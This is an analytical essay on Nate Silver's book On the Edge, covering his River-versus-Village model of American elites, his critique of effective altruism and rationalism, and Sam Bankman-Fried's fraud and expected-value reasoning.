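# Nate Silver's River and Village, and his account of effective altruism and rationalism

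## What Silver means by the River and the Village

The River and the Village are Nate Silver's names for two rival parts of the American elite. Silver is a statistician, best known for forecasting elections. His River includes poker players, venture capitalists, hedge-fund traders and other people who make a living from calculated risk. His Village is the liberal establishment of universities, newspapers and government. In *On the Edge*, Silver (2024) argues that the River has been winning, that its people hold a growing share of American money and power, and that outsiders know little about how they think.

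Silver came to the subject through poker. In the book's introduction, which WBUR's *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024) reprints, he describes quitting a consulting job during the online poker boom and playing professionally between 2004 and 2007. In late 2006 Congress passed a homeland security bill that included rules severely restricting payments to online poker sites. Weak players left, the remaining games became hard to beat, and Silver began to follow politics, partly because he wanted the people responsible to lose their jobs too. In 2008 he founded FiveThirtyEight, a website that turned polls into probabilities and eventually had tens of millions of readers. He left it in 2023 and now writes a newsletter, Silver Bulletin.

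*On the Edge* opens in April 2021 at a casino in Hollywood, Florida, with the first major American poker tournament since the start of the pandemic. A seat cost $3,500, plexiglass dividers separated the players, and 2,482 people entered, up from 1,360 two years before. Silver finished 161st and lost money on the trip. He came away thinking that COVID had exposed usually hidden differences in people's appetite for risk, and that these differences were growing among Americans well beyond poker. He also decided that the world of poker players, and of people who think like them, was the one where he fitted in.

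### The River

Silver told WBUR that Riverians, his word for the River's members, combine an analytical approach with extreme competitiveness. The book sorts their traits into two clusters, quoted at length in *Book Review* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former sports bettor who counts himself a Riverian. The "cognitive cluster" includes abstract and analytical reasoning and what Silver calls model building, the habit of deriving general rules from particular observations. The "personality cluster" includes a wish to beat the market, intense competitiveness and a tolerance for risk.

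Expected value, the average outcome of a choice with each possible result weighted by its probability, unites the first cluster. Suppose there is $100 in a poker pot and an opponent bets another $50. Calling costs $50 and could win $150. If the player estimates a 30 percent chance of winning and there is no more betting to come, the call is worth 0.30 × $150 − 0.70 × $50, or $45 − $35, an average gain of $10. The player should make this call every time, even though it will lose seven times in ten, because any chance of winning above 25 percent is profitable on average.

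Silver thinks about elections the same way. In 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning, while the *Huffington Post* gave him about 2 percent. In a hostile review for The Point (2024), Leif Weatherby and Ben Recht apply both forecasts to a bet that pays a $500 profit if Trump wins and loses $100 if he doesn't. At 2 percent the bet has an expected loss of $88, and at 29 percent an expected profit of $74. After the election, many readers concluded that Silver had got it wrong. Silver thought his forecast was very good, and he writes that the reactions divided the people in his life into members of the tribe and everybody else.

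Decoupling also belongs to the analytical side. It means judging a question apart from its social or political context, such as deciding whether a film is good regardless of what its director has done. The Daily Economy's *Village and River at the Poker Table* quotes Silver's definition, "the ability to block out context", and his contrast with the American left, where he sees people adding context about who is speaking and where an idea came from. Much of the quarrel between the two camps is over this habit, which Riverians regard as mental discipline but which can look to Villagers like a refusal to see what is going on.

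Risk tolerance, in the second cluster, means a willingness to take professional risks, since going against the consensus is not the safest way to build a career. Silver allows that a Riverian may be a "nit", poker slang for an overcautious player, in the rest of life. He also distinguishes independence from contrarianism. A person who picks chocolate because it tastes better is independent, while a person who picks it because a friend picked vanilla is contrarian. He thinks Riverians are often called contrarian when they are only independent.

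Silver divides the River into Upriver, Midriver and Downriver, with an Archipelago offshore. Wu, in *Nate Silver's odds for the future*, describes philosophers and economists upstream, who do the mathematics for lofty reasons such as maximising happiness, then Wall Street traders, and finally card sharks and small-time crypto investors at the river's mouth. Upriver includes effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, and rationalists, a community around websites such as LessWrong that tries to reason better, often with explicit probabilities. *The Village and the River* (Hanania, 2024) also counts both groups as part of the River. Silver had not expected to spend much of his research on philosophers. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a leader of effective altruism, connected them to the rest of the River when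 he told Silver that many poker players and financiers do not care about other people, "but some do".

A reviewer for the Cato Institute reads the same map as a scale of respectability, with degenerate gamblers and con artists at the bottom and philosophers and tech founders at the top. The two readings differ slightly, because founders are hardly more abstract than traders, and only Wu's explains why a philosopher belongs on the map. Some people also move between the regions. In *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, an interview with his former colleague Hickey, Silver mentioned friends who had gone from poker to effective altruism to managing investments, which is better evidence of a real network than a shared vocabulary is.

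### The Village

Silver's book, as quoted by Mowshowitz, defines Villagers as people who work in government, at many news organisations and in some university departments, though perhaps not in more quantitative ones such as economics. Their politics are left of centre and tied to the Democratic Party. The Daily Economy reports that Silver's newsletter more bluntly called the Village "basically the liberal establishment". The prime example is Harvard, which Silver calls "the grand cathedral atop the hill" in a quotation from *The men who risk everything* (Patrikarakos, 2024). The article also reports his view that the hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman won a symbolic victory for the River by helping to drive out Harvard's president. Silver tried to describe the Village kindly to Hickey, saying that it cares about community and decides by consensus, which makes it wary of risk and prone to ejecting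 people who say the wrong thing.

Before the book, Silver called much of what became the Village the "Indigo Blob". He meant the blurring of nominally nonpartisan institutions, such as newspapers, universities and public health bodies, into openly Democratic ones. He chose indigo because it shades into the Democrats' blue. The older term described how institutions had merged, while "the Village" describes a kind of person, with a temperament as well as a party, and most of the problems critics have found come from that change.

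"Village" also predates Silver's use of it. In The Point, Weatherby and Recht trace it to the columnist Eric Alterman and to the progressive blogs of the Bush years, whose writers used it to mock centrist Washington insiders. Silver was blogging on one of those sites, Daily Kos, in 2008. His use of the word is also derisive, but its targets are somewhat further to the left.

According to The Daily Economy's summary of the book, the Village accuses Riverians of only pretending to love competition, while they play games rigged in their favour, risk less than they let on and overlook their own privileges. The Village also thinks they are naive about politics. Its members see features of a fascist movement in Trump's Republican Party and want unity against it, so they think anyone who insists on arguing each question separately is wasting time at best.

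Riverians answer that Villagers follow social and political fads, and that Villagers' claims to expertise have become hard to tell apart from Democratic partisanship. Riverians distrust political parties in general because parties tie together positions on dozens of unrelated issues. They defend free speech as a cultural norm as well as a legal right. The Daily Economy's *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating* reports that Silver attributes the phrase "neurotic scolds", used of Villagers, to Silicon Valley. Silver dates the open hostility to 2016, when part of the Village blamed Facebook for Trump's victory. He treats Google's firing of James Damore, an engineer who wrote a memo about sex differences and the company's diversity policies, as another turning point, because people in Silicon Valley had thought they were free to voice unpopular and even stupid ideas.

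Silver told Hickey that he finds each side's criticisms of the other mostly true.

### Hard cases

Most Americans belong to neither camp, and Silver does not claim to sort the whole population. He told Hickey that both groups are "the one percent", then revised this to perhaps half a percent each. In The Point, Weatherby and Recht criticize his map for leaving out autoworkers, librarians, schoolteachers and farmers.

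Andrew Gelman's *Uncertainty is unpleasant and we work hard to talk it away* raises an objection that this reply does not answer. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia who likes poker and is fairly sure he belongs to the River, asks where Silver would put the Republican senator Ted Cruz. Cruz does not seem like a gambler, works in Washington and spends much of his time telling other people what to do, but his politics are far from left of centre. The Republican justices of the Supreme Court have had very risk-averse careers, and they are not in the Village either. The scheme therefore leaves out roughly half of the people who run the country. Gelman suggests either dividing the Village between the parties or adding a third place, the Fort, for people with the Village's caution and conservative politics.

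A defender of Silver could fairly say that the River and the Village can be rivals without being the only two elites. But Silver's definition of the Village is still a problem, because it combines a temperament (cautious, consensual, credentialed) with a party. If temperament defines the Village, Justice Samuel Alito belongs to it, but if party does, the contrast with the River is no longer mainly about risk. Silver partly acknowledged the problem when he told Hickey that the Village includes government "particularly when a Democrat" is in office.

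Trump fits none of the three. He has owned casinos and plainly enjoys some kinds of risk, but he does not reason in probabilities. Mowshowitz puts him in a separate region, the Wilderness, with the voters who hate the Village and find the River just as alien. The Wilderness differs from the Fort in that it is the Village's natural enemy, whereas Alito is more like the Village's mirror image. Adding ordinary citizens as "the People" brings Silver's two camps to five. Each addition is sensible, and together they suggest that Silver described one part of American politics well but treated it as the whole.

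People who compete hard without calculating are also a problem for the River's definition. Silver profiles an astronaut, an athlete, an explorer, a lieutenant general and an inventor, all of whom took large risks, some of them physical. He concedes that they are not quantitative, but calls them rigorous thinkers and says they are "definitely not part of the Village". Yet the general, H. R. McMaster, was national security adviser in the White House, and another of the book's successful risk-takers, Katalin Karikó, won a Nobel Prize for the research behind the mRNA vaccines. Silver's definition places government and university science in the Village. He seems to classify these people by their character, although elsewhere he classifies people by their employer.

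The opposite case, an analytical person who dislikes risk, is common, and Gelman gives himself as an example. At home he is a "risk-fearing normie" with a secure job and no debts. As a statistician, he weighs uncertainty professionally. In his career he has been closer to an obsessive, writing a textbook on Bayesian statistics when people told him it was not a savvy move. He suspects that everyone is a similar mixture. Silver acknowledges the difficulty in his introduction, where he writes that researchers disagree about whether some people take more risks in general or only in particular domains. His example is Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor on President Biden's COVID advisory board, who avoided eating inside restaurants for fear of long COVID but boasted of riding a motorcycle.

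If risk-taking does vary so much from one domain to the next, the claim that it goes with analytical thinking needs evidence. Silver relies on his reporting, which included years of interviews and many days in casinos. He offers no survey or test that measures both clusters of traits in the same people. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Silver says that no comprehensive catalogue of the politics of Silicon Valley's leaders exists and that he is giving his impressions as a reporter. Those impressions are hard to generalise because of whom he chose to interview. Poker players who cannot calculate go broke, and those who hate risk never turn professional, so anyone who interviews successful professionals will find the two clusters together, whether or not they go together in the population at large. When Hickey raised a version of this problem, that books like Silver's tend to interview only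 winners, Silver called it a fair criticism and pointed to the few losers he had included.

Weatherby and Recht's main charge in The Point is that some of those winners hardly gamble at all. They argue that the people who really succeed in Silver's world are the casino owners, who take no risk because the odds guarantee them a profit. They also say that slot machines enrich the house by impoverishing the people who play them, and that Silver blames the addicts. Their argument about risk undermines the book's subtitle, *The Art of Risking Everything*, more than the definition of the River. Casino owners calculate expected value better than their customers do and compete fiercely for their business, so they are analytical and competitive enough for the River, even though they don't need courage.

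Silver says nearly the same about venture capitalists. After Andreessen Horowitz showed him private data on its returns, he told Hickey that a top firm that spreads its money over many long shots will have good years and great years, but never a bad one. He said founders have to love risk, since each bets about ten years on one idea, but he was not sure that their investors do. Patrikarakos quotes his worry that if a few firms cannot lose, venture capital comes to resemble the institutions it set out to disrupt.

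Establishment bodies also profit from gambling. Americans lost about $30 billion to state lotteries in 2022, half of what they lost to licensed casinos and online gambling, and the government keeps an average of about 35 cents of every dollar spent on tickets. Wall Street is also hard to place. Silver defines it as part of the River, but he describes it to Hickey as old money, close to the establishment and full of large donors to the Democrats. The division between the River and the Village depends on style and social circle at least as much as on who bears risk.

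Silver calls Riverians his tribe. Weatherby and Recht accuse him of siding with them on every page, and they see a conflict of interest in his paid work for Polymarket, a market where people bet on elections and other events. An unsigned review in Kirkus Reviews found the two-camp model interesting but liable to "fall apart if pushed too far", partly because many Riverians start life with large advantages. But Silver is harder on individual Riverians than his critics allow. The book covers Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive convicted of fraud, and Silver told Hickey that some of his subjects are "difficult assholes", that several of the industries are predatory, and that venture capitalists back too few women and minority founders. His categories flatter Riverians more than his portraits of them do, since "analytical" and "competitive" are more complimentary than "risk-averse". Even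 Mowshowitz, who thinks the River is real, calls such schemes "a fake framework", though he thinks every book of this kind needs one.

### Musk, Thiel and the Trump administration

In 2024 Silver also told Hickey that he guessed a survey of the River would find more Harris voters than Trump voters, because most of its people are college-educated professionals. Many of them used to call themselves apolitical. They thought Trump was bad and authoritarian, didn't vote for him, and wanted to work on other problems. But Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, two of the book's five main characters, supported Trump by then. Musk spent the first months of 2025 running the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to cut federal spending and staff. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

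This is awkward for a scheme in which government belongs to the Village and Riverians distrust parties. Mowshowitz offered an answer before Musk took office. He argues that when the Village turns on a Riverian, that person may end up in the Wilderness, adopt its full set of opinions and give up the River's habits of thought. He names Musk as the example. The argument has some merit, but if a Riverian who starts to reason badly is no longer a Riverian, nothing a Riverian does can count against the River.

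Silver's explanation is better because it counts Musk as part of the River. Part of the explanation is self-interest. Rich businessmen dislike higher taxes, unions and antitrust enforcement, and the Biden administration had reportedly left Tesla out of its electric-car events because the company's workers had no union. The rest is psychological. A person who wins two enormous bets against the consensus stops believing that the consensus can be right. Musk had won such bets with two companies, and Thiel had won several, including his backing of Trump in 2016. On this account, their politics grew out of the same traits that made them rich, but they stayed competitive after they had stopped calculating the odds.

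## Silver's case for and against effective altruism and rationalism

Effective altruists have roughly the opposite fault to Musk and Thiel, who, on Silver's account, kept competing after they had stopped calculating. In July 2024 Silver told the economist Tyler Cowen that effective altruists have the River's analytical skills but are less competitive than other Riverians (*Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players*, Conversations with Tyler, 2024). Silver defines Riverians by both traits, so he includes effective altruists in the River even though he considers them weaker in one of them. He said that he mostly likes them, but he worries that clever people who don't compete are easy to take advantage of.

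### Two overlapping movements

Effective altruism is more a project than a doctrine. Some of its members compare charities and donate to the ones they rate highest, and others choose careers in the same way. Rob Wiblin interviewed Silver in September 2024 for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives this kind of career advice. Wiblin guessed that about half the movement's giving goes to global health and wellbeing, and the rest to more speculative work, including on AI and future pandemics.

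Rationalism is about how to think, though dw2blog describes a community that also wants the world to take threats to humanity's future more seriously. Rationalism and effective altruism share many members, and both developed in Oxford, the San Francisco Bay Area and online. Silver told Wiblin that profiling ten or twelve people would cover most of their intellectual history, although he thinks the movements are less alike than outsiders assume.

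Silver distinguishes effective altruists from rationalists mostly by their manners. In *On the Edge*, effective altruists are reserved, well spoken and careful of their public image, while rationalists will say whatever they think is true, however badly people react. Similarly, according to the politics newsletter Slow Boring, rationalists understand that a true statement can have bad political effects, but the practice of rationalism requires them to disregard those effects.

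Wiblin said a friend had responded to Silver's portrait of effective altruists with "I wish that were true" and did not know which ones Silver had been talking to. Wiblin thought the distinction was somewhat real, and he defended effective altruists' caution. He argued that if the most important problems are poverty, factory farming and dangerous technologies, a public fight about something else damages credibility and gains little. Silver would still like effective altruists to be somewhat more outspoken, because he thinks voicing an unpopular idea is often altruistic in itself. The speaker takes the blame, and others who privately agree may then find it easier to speak up. Both arguments are reasonable, but Wiblin's is better suited to an organisation with a mission and Silver's to an individual writer.

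When Silver spoke to Cowen again, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025), he was less careful to separate the two. He called the AI safety and rationalist community "a bubble", and said the people at Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley, were weird and proud of it, even by the standards of the weird people he knows. He credited them with being open-minded and willing to experiment, including with polyamory, but thought they underrated political constraints and people's ability to adapt. He blamed some of this on geography, since he finds the West Coast's social norms increasingly unlike the rest of the country's. For example, he said a Bay Area house party may not have much wine, which would be sacrilege in New York. These are a visitor's impressions, and a conference selects for enthusiasts, so they apply more to the movement's social core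 than to everyone who donates or reads the websites.

### What Silver credits

When Wiblin asked whether anyone gives money away better than effective altruists do, Silver could think only of the Gates Foundation, which he sees as close to them in spirit. He said a donation for malaria nets in Africa must do "100,000x or something" as much good as a gift to Harvard's endowment.

That figure is a guess, and an extreme one. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* cites an estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that malaria nets save a life for about $5,500 on average. If Silver's multiple were right, Harvard would need $550 million to do as much good as saving one life. He then added that the endowment might be bad for society, in which case no multiple makes sense. But his comparison would hold with a much smaller multiple. Even at a hundredth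 of his figure, Harvard would need $5.5 million to match one life saved, and a donor could still choose easily between the two.

Silver is also glad that billionaires give away large fortunes and try to check that the money is well spent. He has little patience with people who object to a donation because they dislike the donor.

His other main point in favour is that societies have to make trade-offs whether or not anyone admits it. The book's example is a dog named Dakota, who ran into the New York subway about an hour before rush hour. The transit authority had to choose between protecting her and running the F train, one of the busiest commuter lines between Manhattan and Brooklyn. It stopped the train. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this delayed 20,000 passengers by 15 minutes each. That is 5,000 hours, worth $100,000 at $20 an hour. The authority would then have valued Dakota's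 life at $100,000 or more, even if nobody there did the sum. Silver also pointed out that one of the delayed passengers might have been an emergency worker on the way to a hospital.

Silver thinks governments should do such calculations far more often, within limits that protect individual rights. His best example is the distribution of COVID vaccines. Because the risk of death rises steeply with age, Britain started with the oldest people and worked down. American officials tried to balance several aims, including equity, in a complicated scheme that he thought made little sense. Governments spend much more than charities, so he regards better public spending as a neglected cause for effective altruists. Wiblin replied that Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, already supported some groups working on this kind of problem, though it was not the main focus.

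### Models without feedback

Silver thinks that effective altruists have less at stake than poker players and so learn less about the limits of their models. A poker player with a bad model loses money and finds out fairly soon that the model is wrong. A donor who overestimates what a charity achieves doesn't go broke, and the people who could correct the mistake may live on another continent.

The problem gets worse as the easy gains run out. Gamblers find the large edges first and then compete over small ones, where a slight error turns a good bet into a losing one. Similarly, if estimates are three times too high, a charity that looks ten times better than the alternative is still better, but one that looks 20 percent better is not. Silver was describing a danger more than an actual failure, since he thought Open Philanthropy's charitable work was probably still doing a lot of good.

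The criticism applies unevenly, because researchers can measure malaria where charities have handed out nets, but no one can observe the pandemic that a grant prevented. Silver has a similar difficulty in his own work. In *Nate Silver on making sense of SBF*, the Effective Altruism Forum's 2024 post about the interview, Wiblin describes an academic paper's calculation that it would take 24 presidential elections, or 96 years, to show with 95 percent confidence that a forecaster who is right three times in four beats random guessing. Silver answered that he also forecasts primaries, hundreds of congressional races and many sports events, and that his probabilities have proved accurate. Effective altruists could similarly test their judgment on questions that resolve within a year or two. This would help, although someone who is good at short-range questions can still be wrong about the end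 of the century.

Silver also worries that people come to take rough estimates too seriously. They first call a number a back-of-the-envelope guess, but later they become committed to it, or the warning gets lost as the number passes from one person to the next. His example was the attempt to compare the welfare of different animals. He recalled an argument, though he wasn't sure who had made it, that an elephant would be worth more than a person based on the number of neurons.

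Wiblin thought that an expected-value estimate should be one consideration among several, alongside common sense and other people's opinions, and that people in the movement had more or less always said so. That is a fair description of the advice, but Silver's complaint is that people forget it. Dakota's case shows that refusing to estimate doesn't solve the problem either. It would be better to give a range of error with the estimate and check whether the decision changes anywhere within it. The choice between malaria nets and Harvard clearly stays the same across the range. Silver doubts that this is true of the more exotic causes, and he told Cowen in 2025 that he was happy for some people to worry about the welfare of shrimp while he stayed with more tractable problems.

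### Utilitarianism, and the rule version Silver prefers

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces at least as much wellbeing as any alternative. Its impartial form counts everyone's wellbeing equally, so a stranger's life matters as much as a friend's. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of effective altruism, argued for this by imagining a child drowning in a pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in to save the child, even if it ruins expensive shoes. Singer asks why the duty should be weaker when the child is far away and could be saved by a donation.

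Silver replies with a parable of his own, which Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, quotes in a 2024 review of the book. Silver asks readers to think of the ten people who matter most to them. Someone offers to save eleven random people from around the world in exchange for painlessly killing those ten. A strict impartial utilitarian has to accept, because more people would live. McCluskey says he is too selfish to accept.

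The parable is effective, but it tests partiality toward loved ones and reluctance to kill at the same time. Singer's passer-by gives up some shoes, while Silver's reader has to agree to a killing. Many people would also refuse to kill ten strangers to save eleven others, and partiality can't explain that refusal. So the parable is good evidence against a morality that only adds up lives, but weaker evidence that it is acceptable to favour loved ones. It has very little bearing on whether someone with money to spare should buy malaria nets.

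Silver also finds strict utilitarianism too demanding and too complicated to live by. He dislikes Singer's suggestion that a person who has given something to charity should still feel guilty about a good dinner and a bottle of French wine. He is "almost ready to endorse" rule utilitarianism, in which people follow the general rules that would lead to the best results instead of calculating the results of each act. Under such rules, a doctor would not kill one patient to give organs to five others, because everyone would be afraid to go to hospitals that allowed it.

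Wiblin raised the standard philosophical objection that nobody can say how general the rules should be. "Keep promises" is a rule, and so is "keep promises unless breaking one would save a life". With enough exceptions, following the rule means doing whatever is best in each case, which is ordinary utilitarianism again. He still thought rules were much better to advocate in practice. Rule utilitarianism also solves less of Silver's problem than he suggests, because rule utilitarians normally count everyone's wellbeing equally when choosing the rules. The rules can allow parents to put their own children first, but only because the world goes better when parents do.

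People disagree about how much of this applies to effective altruism. William MacAskill told the political writer Yascha Mounk that people confuse the movement's basic ideas, which he considers uncontroversial, with utilitarianism. Wiblin remembers that early on, the movement tried to keep the good part of utilitarianism, helping others a great deal with little sacrifice to oneself, and discard the rest. McCluskey, who usually counts himself an effective altruist, says Silver makes the movement sound more utilitarian than it is in practice. He says the hardcore utilitarians mostly write philosophy, while the people who choose where the money goes tend to weigh several moral theories against one another, as Silver does himself.

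*The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (2016), a review essay on books by Singer and MacAskill, anticipated Silver's utilitarian reading of the movement. It calls both men utilitarians and says that utilitarianism's shadow "looms large" over both books. Silver is probably right that many of the movement's ideas came from utilitarianism, but accepting those ideas doesn't seem to commit a donor to the whole philosophy. For example, a donor can think it wrong to steal for charity and still want to know which charity saves more lives.

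### One label over too many causes

Silver thinks effective altruism has combined six or seven intellectual influences because the people involved drank coffee together or met online. Some care about animals, others about prediction markets or speeding up technology. Some want good publicity, while others want to discuss genetics. He expects the contradictions to become harder to ignore as the movement grows.

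Silver's remedy is to break up effective altruism, as the US government broke up Standard Oil. He suggested an American branch and an Oxford branch, or separate organisations for philanthropy and existential risk, with one big conference a year. Later in the interview he proposed coloured teams. The purple team would maximise philanthropy and worry about public relations, and a red team would be closer to the rationalists and make free speech a core cause. He also mentioned orange, blue, yellow and green teams, without saying what they would do.

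Wiblin was sympathetic. He said some people had thought the movement was too broad fifteen years earlier, and he half wished they had won, since outsiders can't tell whether effective altruists are "the poverty people" or "the AI people". Silver's evidence is thin, however. He mentioned that the number of countries tends to grow over time and that some smaller countries handled COVID better than the large democracies, but neither observation has much bearing on charities.

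Splitting effective altruism into separate teams also has a drawback that neither of them discussed. Effective altruists are supposed to ask whether the next million dollars would do more good in one cause than in another, and teams with their own budgets have good reason to stop asking. New names would not separate the teams' reputations either if the same few donors paid for all of them. Standard Oil's breakup, similarly, gave its shareholders shares in the companies that replaced it. Separate funders and boards would do more than new names, and Silver's wish for competing teams suggests that kind of separation.

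### The exploitation argument

Silver's most unusual criticism comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a large enough population, someone will find and use every opening for gain.
2. People who trust others readily, and who are no more loyal to their own group than to strangers, offer such an opening.
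3. So, sooner or later, someone will exploit them.

This rests on the idea of an equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Silver explained it to Wiblin with rock-paper-scissors. If Wiblin always throws rock, Silver can win by always throwing paper. But then Silver is predictable too, and Wiblin can switch to scissors. The cycle stops only when both players choose at random, throwing each option a third of the time.

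Suppose the loser pays the winner $1, and Wiblin throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If Silver always throws paper, he wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 25 cents a round. If Wiblin instead throws each a third of the time, as he would in equilibrium, every reply wins as often as it loses, and Silver has no habit to exploit. Silver thinks that a movement known for its good faith does have a habit that opponents can exploit.

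Silver uses banks to support the premise that someone finds every opening. If a government will rescue firms whose risky bets fail, some firms will notice within years or decades, build the rescue into their models and bet accordingly. The mechanism is plausible, but it can be slow even when there is money to be made. Silver told Cowen in 2025 that Polymarket had opened with a 7 percent chance that Zohran Mamdani would be the Democrats' next presidential nominee, although Mamdani was born in Uganda and cannot be president. "Sooner or later" could also mean thirty years, and the good a charity did before a swindler found it would still count. The opening must also be worth exploiting, and a movement with billionaire donors is a more attractive target than a philosophy reading group with no money.

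The premise about trusting and impartial people treats two different traits as one. The evidence for trust is decent. Silver's book quotes a remark he attributes to Oliver Habryka, a prominent rationalist, that effective altruism in 2022 felt like "the world's biggest trust bubble". Silver contrasts its members with poker players, who have met plenty of clever people on winning streaks and have learned to doubt them. Wiblin thought the community had become less trusting since the collapse of FTX, the crypto exchange, and Silver agreed that its level of trust was perhaps about right now, though probably still a little too high. But Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm with its own money at stake, had also praised FTX's founder, so competitive people with good reason to be suspicious can make the same mistake.

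Cowen told Silver that there is no "incentive compatibility" without some partiality, meaning that a group's rules hold up only if its members have reasons of their own to follow them. That is a serious point about how to keep a group together, but it doesn't show that impartial giving is a weakness for others to exploit. A family that accepts a malaria net hasn't exploited the donor, who wanted the family to have it. In rock-paper-scissors, one side's gain is the other's loss, which isn't true of most charity. Silver's other comparison, between a football team that trains hard and one that just wants to have fun, has the same limitation. It applies when movements compete for donors, recruits or political influence, but much less when they hand out nets.

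A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Silver uses the concepts of formal game theory incorrectly. The comment gives no details, but it seems right in at least one place. Silver described rule utilitarianism as "solving for the equilibrium", since rule utilitarians consider what happens if everyone behaves in a certain way. But an equilibrium also requires that no one would gain by behaving differently. If everyone trusted everyone and nobody lied, the results would be excellent, but the first liar would do very well. Silver's own argument about exploitation depends on this difference.

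Wiblin mentioned a stronger version from the book, in which people who spend their resources on strangers lose out to people who don't, and eventually disappear. A limit on giving answers this well. Silver thinks that giving 10 percent of one's income is not a bad idea, because it meets people halfway, and McCluskey stresses how far it is from being altruistic in every decision. Someone who earns $100,000 and gives away $10,000 still has $90,000 for a family, savings and a career, and is unlikely to lose out to people who give nothing. The limit protects much less against fraud, because a thousand such donors still give $10 million a year between them, which is enough to attract a swindler.

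The other option is clearer boundaries. Wiblin suggested that Silver's argument seemed to call for a community that looks after its members more and helps strangers less, and he could already imagine the criticism. Silver did want effective altruists to defend their group and be "somewhat partial" toward it. But a boundary protects members only from outsiders. If members trust one another because they are members, a dishonest person has even more reason to join, and the trust bubble of 2022 was largely trust among insiders. Silver's call for robust ways of detecting fraud comes closer to a solution. Independent audits, limits on what any one donor can control and a habit of listening to former colleagues would make exploitation harder, and effective altruists could adopt them without caring any less about strangers.

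## Sam Bankman-Fried and the limits of expected value

Sam Bankman-Fried is the swindler Silver has in mind. He co-founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and later started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade. FTX became the second-largest crypto exchange in the world, and, according to Central Banking's *Book notes*, *Forbes* ranked him 41st among the world's richest people. He said he was earning money to give it away. Before FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours introduced him to its listeners as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects. It later added a note withdrawing its endorsement.

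FTX failed in November 2022. Confino (2024) explains in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* that Bankman-Fried had overextended Alameda on crypto bets and used FTX customers' deposits to cover the losses. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, and Judge Lewis Kaplan later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

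A federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction on June 12, 2026. The court found that he used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" while telling customers their money was safe (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He has since asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

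### Silver's evidence

Silver talked to Bankman-Fried five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy. They spoke over Zoom, in the Bahamas, at an expensive vegan restaurant in Manhattan and at Bankman-Fried's parents' home in California, where he was preparing for trial. Before the arrest, in Silver's retelling, Bankman-Fried said that anyone unwilling to risk ruining their life was a wimp. He also said that people who never miss a flight get to the airport too early. The rule about flights is reasonable as long as there is another flight, because the hours saved over many trips can be worth more than an occasional new ticket.

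In December 2022 Silver visited Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas. Bankman-Fried had already resigned and handed FTX to bankruptcy lawyers, but he could still see the exchange's live trading records. "This cannot get out right now," he told Silver, who soon realised that Bankman-Fried was imagining FTX reopening with himself in a central role.

Silver also draws on Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda and was one of many people to leave it before FTX existed. She considered Bankman-Fried a liability. She said he had told her that prison didn't seem so bad, because he believed he had anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure. Her account calls for some caution because she quit over his behaviour.

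Bankman-Fried's own description of his early management partly supports her, though. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he told Cowen that before starting Alameda he would have given himself an A as a manager, but that a B-minus was more accurate. When things went wrong, or two employees disagreed vehemently, he had no idea what to do. His solution was to make sure everyone knew who made the final decision, probably one person, which settles arguments unless they are about that person.

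### The double-or-nothing bet

Cowen recorded the interview in January 2022, ten months before FTX failed. He asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about the average outcome and not how widely outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried, who had just agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes.

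Cowen then asked whether Bankman-Fried would play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried asked whether the two Earths would be separate, since people might eventually have colonised the second one anyway. He also asked how anyone could know that the odds were real. He then set both doubts aside to consider "the pure hypothetical". When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence".

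Silver described the exchange to Wiblin from memory, and his paraphrase is fair in substance but inaccurate in its details. In his version, Bankman-Fried would repeatedly press a button with a 50 percent chance of blowing up the world, if the other outcome made the world slightly more than twice as good. Silver gets the odds wrong, leaves out the caveats, and makes the answer sound more explicit than it was, since Cowen proposed the game and Bankman-Fried never quite said "I would play". But Bankman-Fried did defend playing on, and both versions offer a small average gain in exchange for roughly even odds of losing everything.

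Each round of Cowen's game multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, about 0.12 percent, or one in 840. The expected value comes entirely from that unlikely case, in which there are 1,024 Earths.

The bet has a problem even for someone who accepts risk-neutrality. Each extra round raises the expected value by 2 percent, so a risk-neutral player should never stop, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. Choices that each seem right by expected value therefore add up to the worst possible plan. Cowen was alluding to the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin game with an infinite expected payout in which nearly every player wins very little. Bankman-Fried told him that expected value becomes confusing once infinite quantities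 are involved, but he didn't apply this to a game with no last round.

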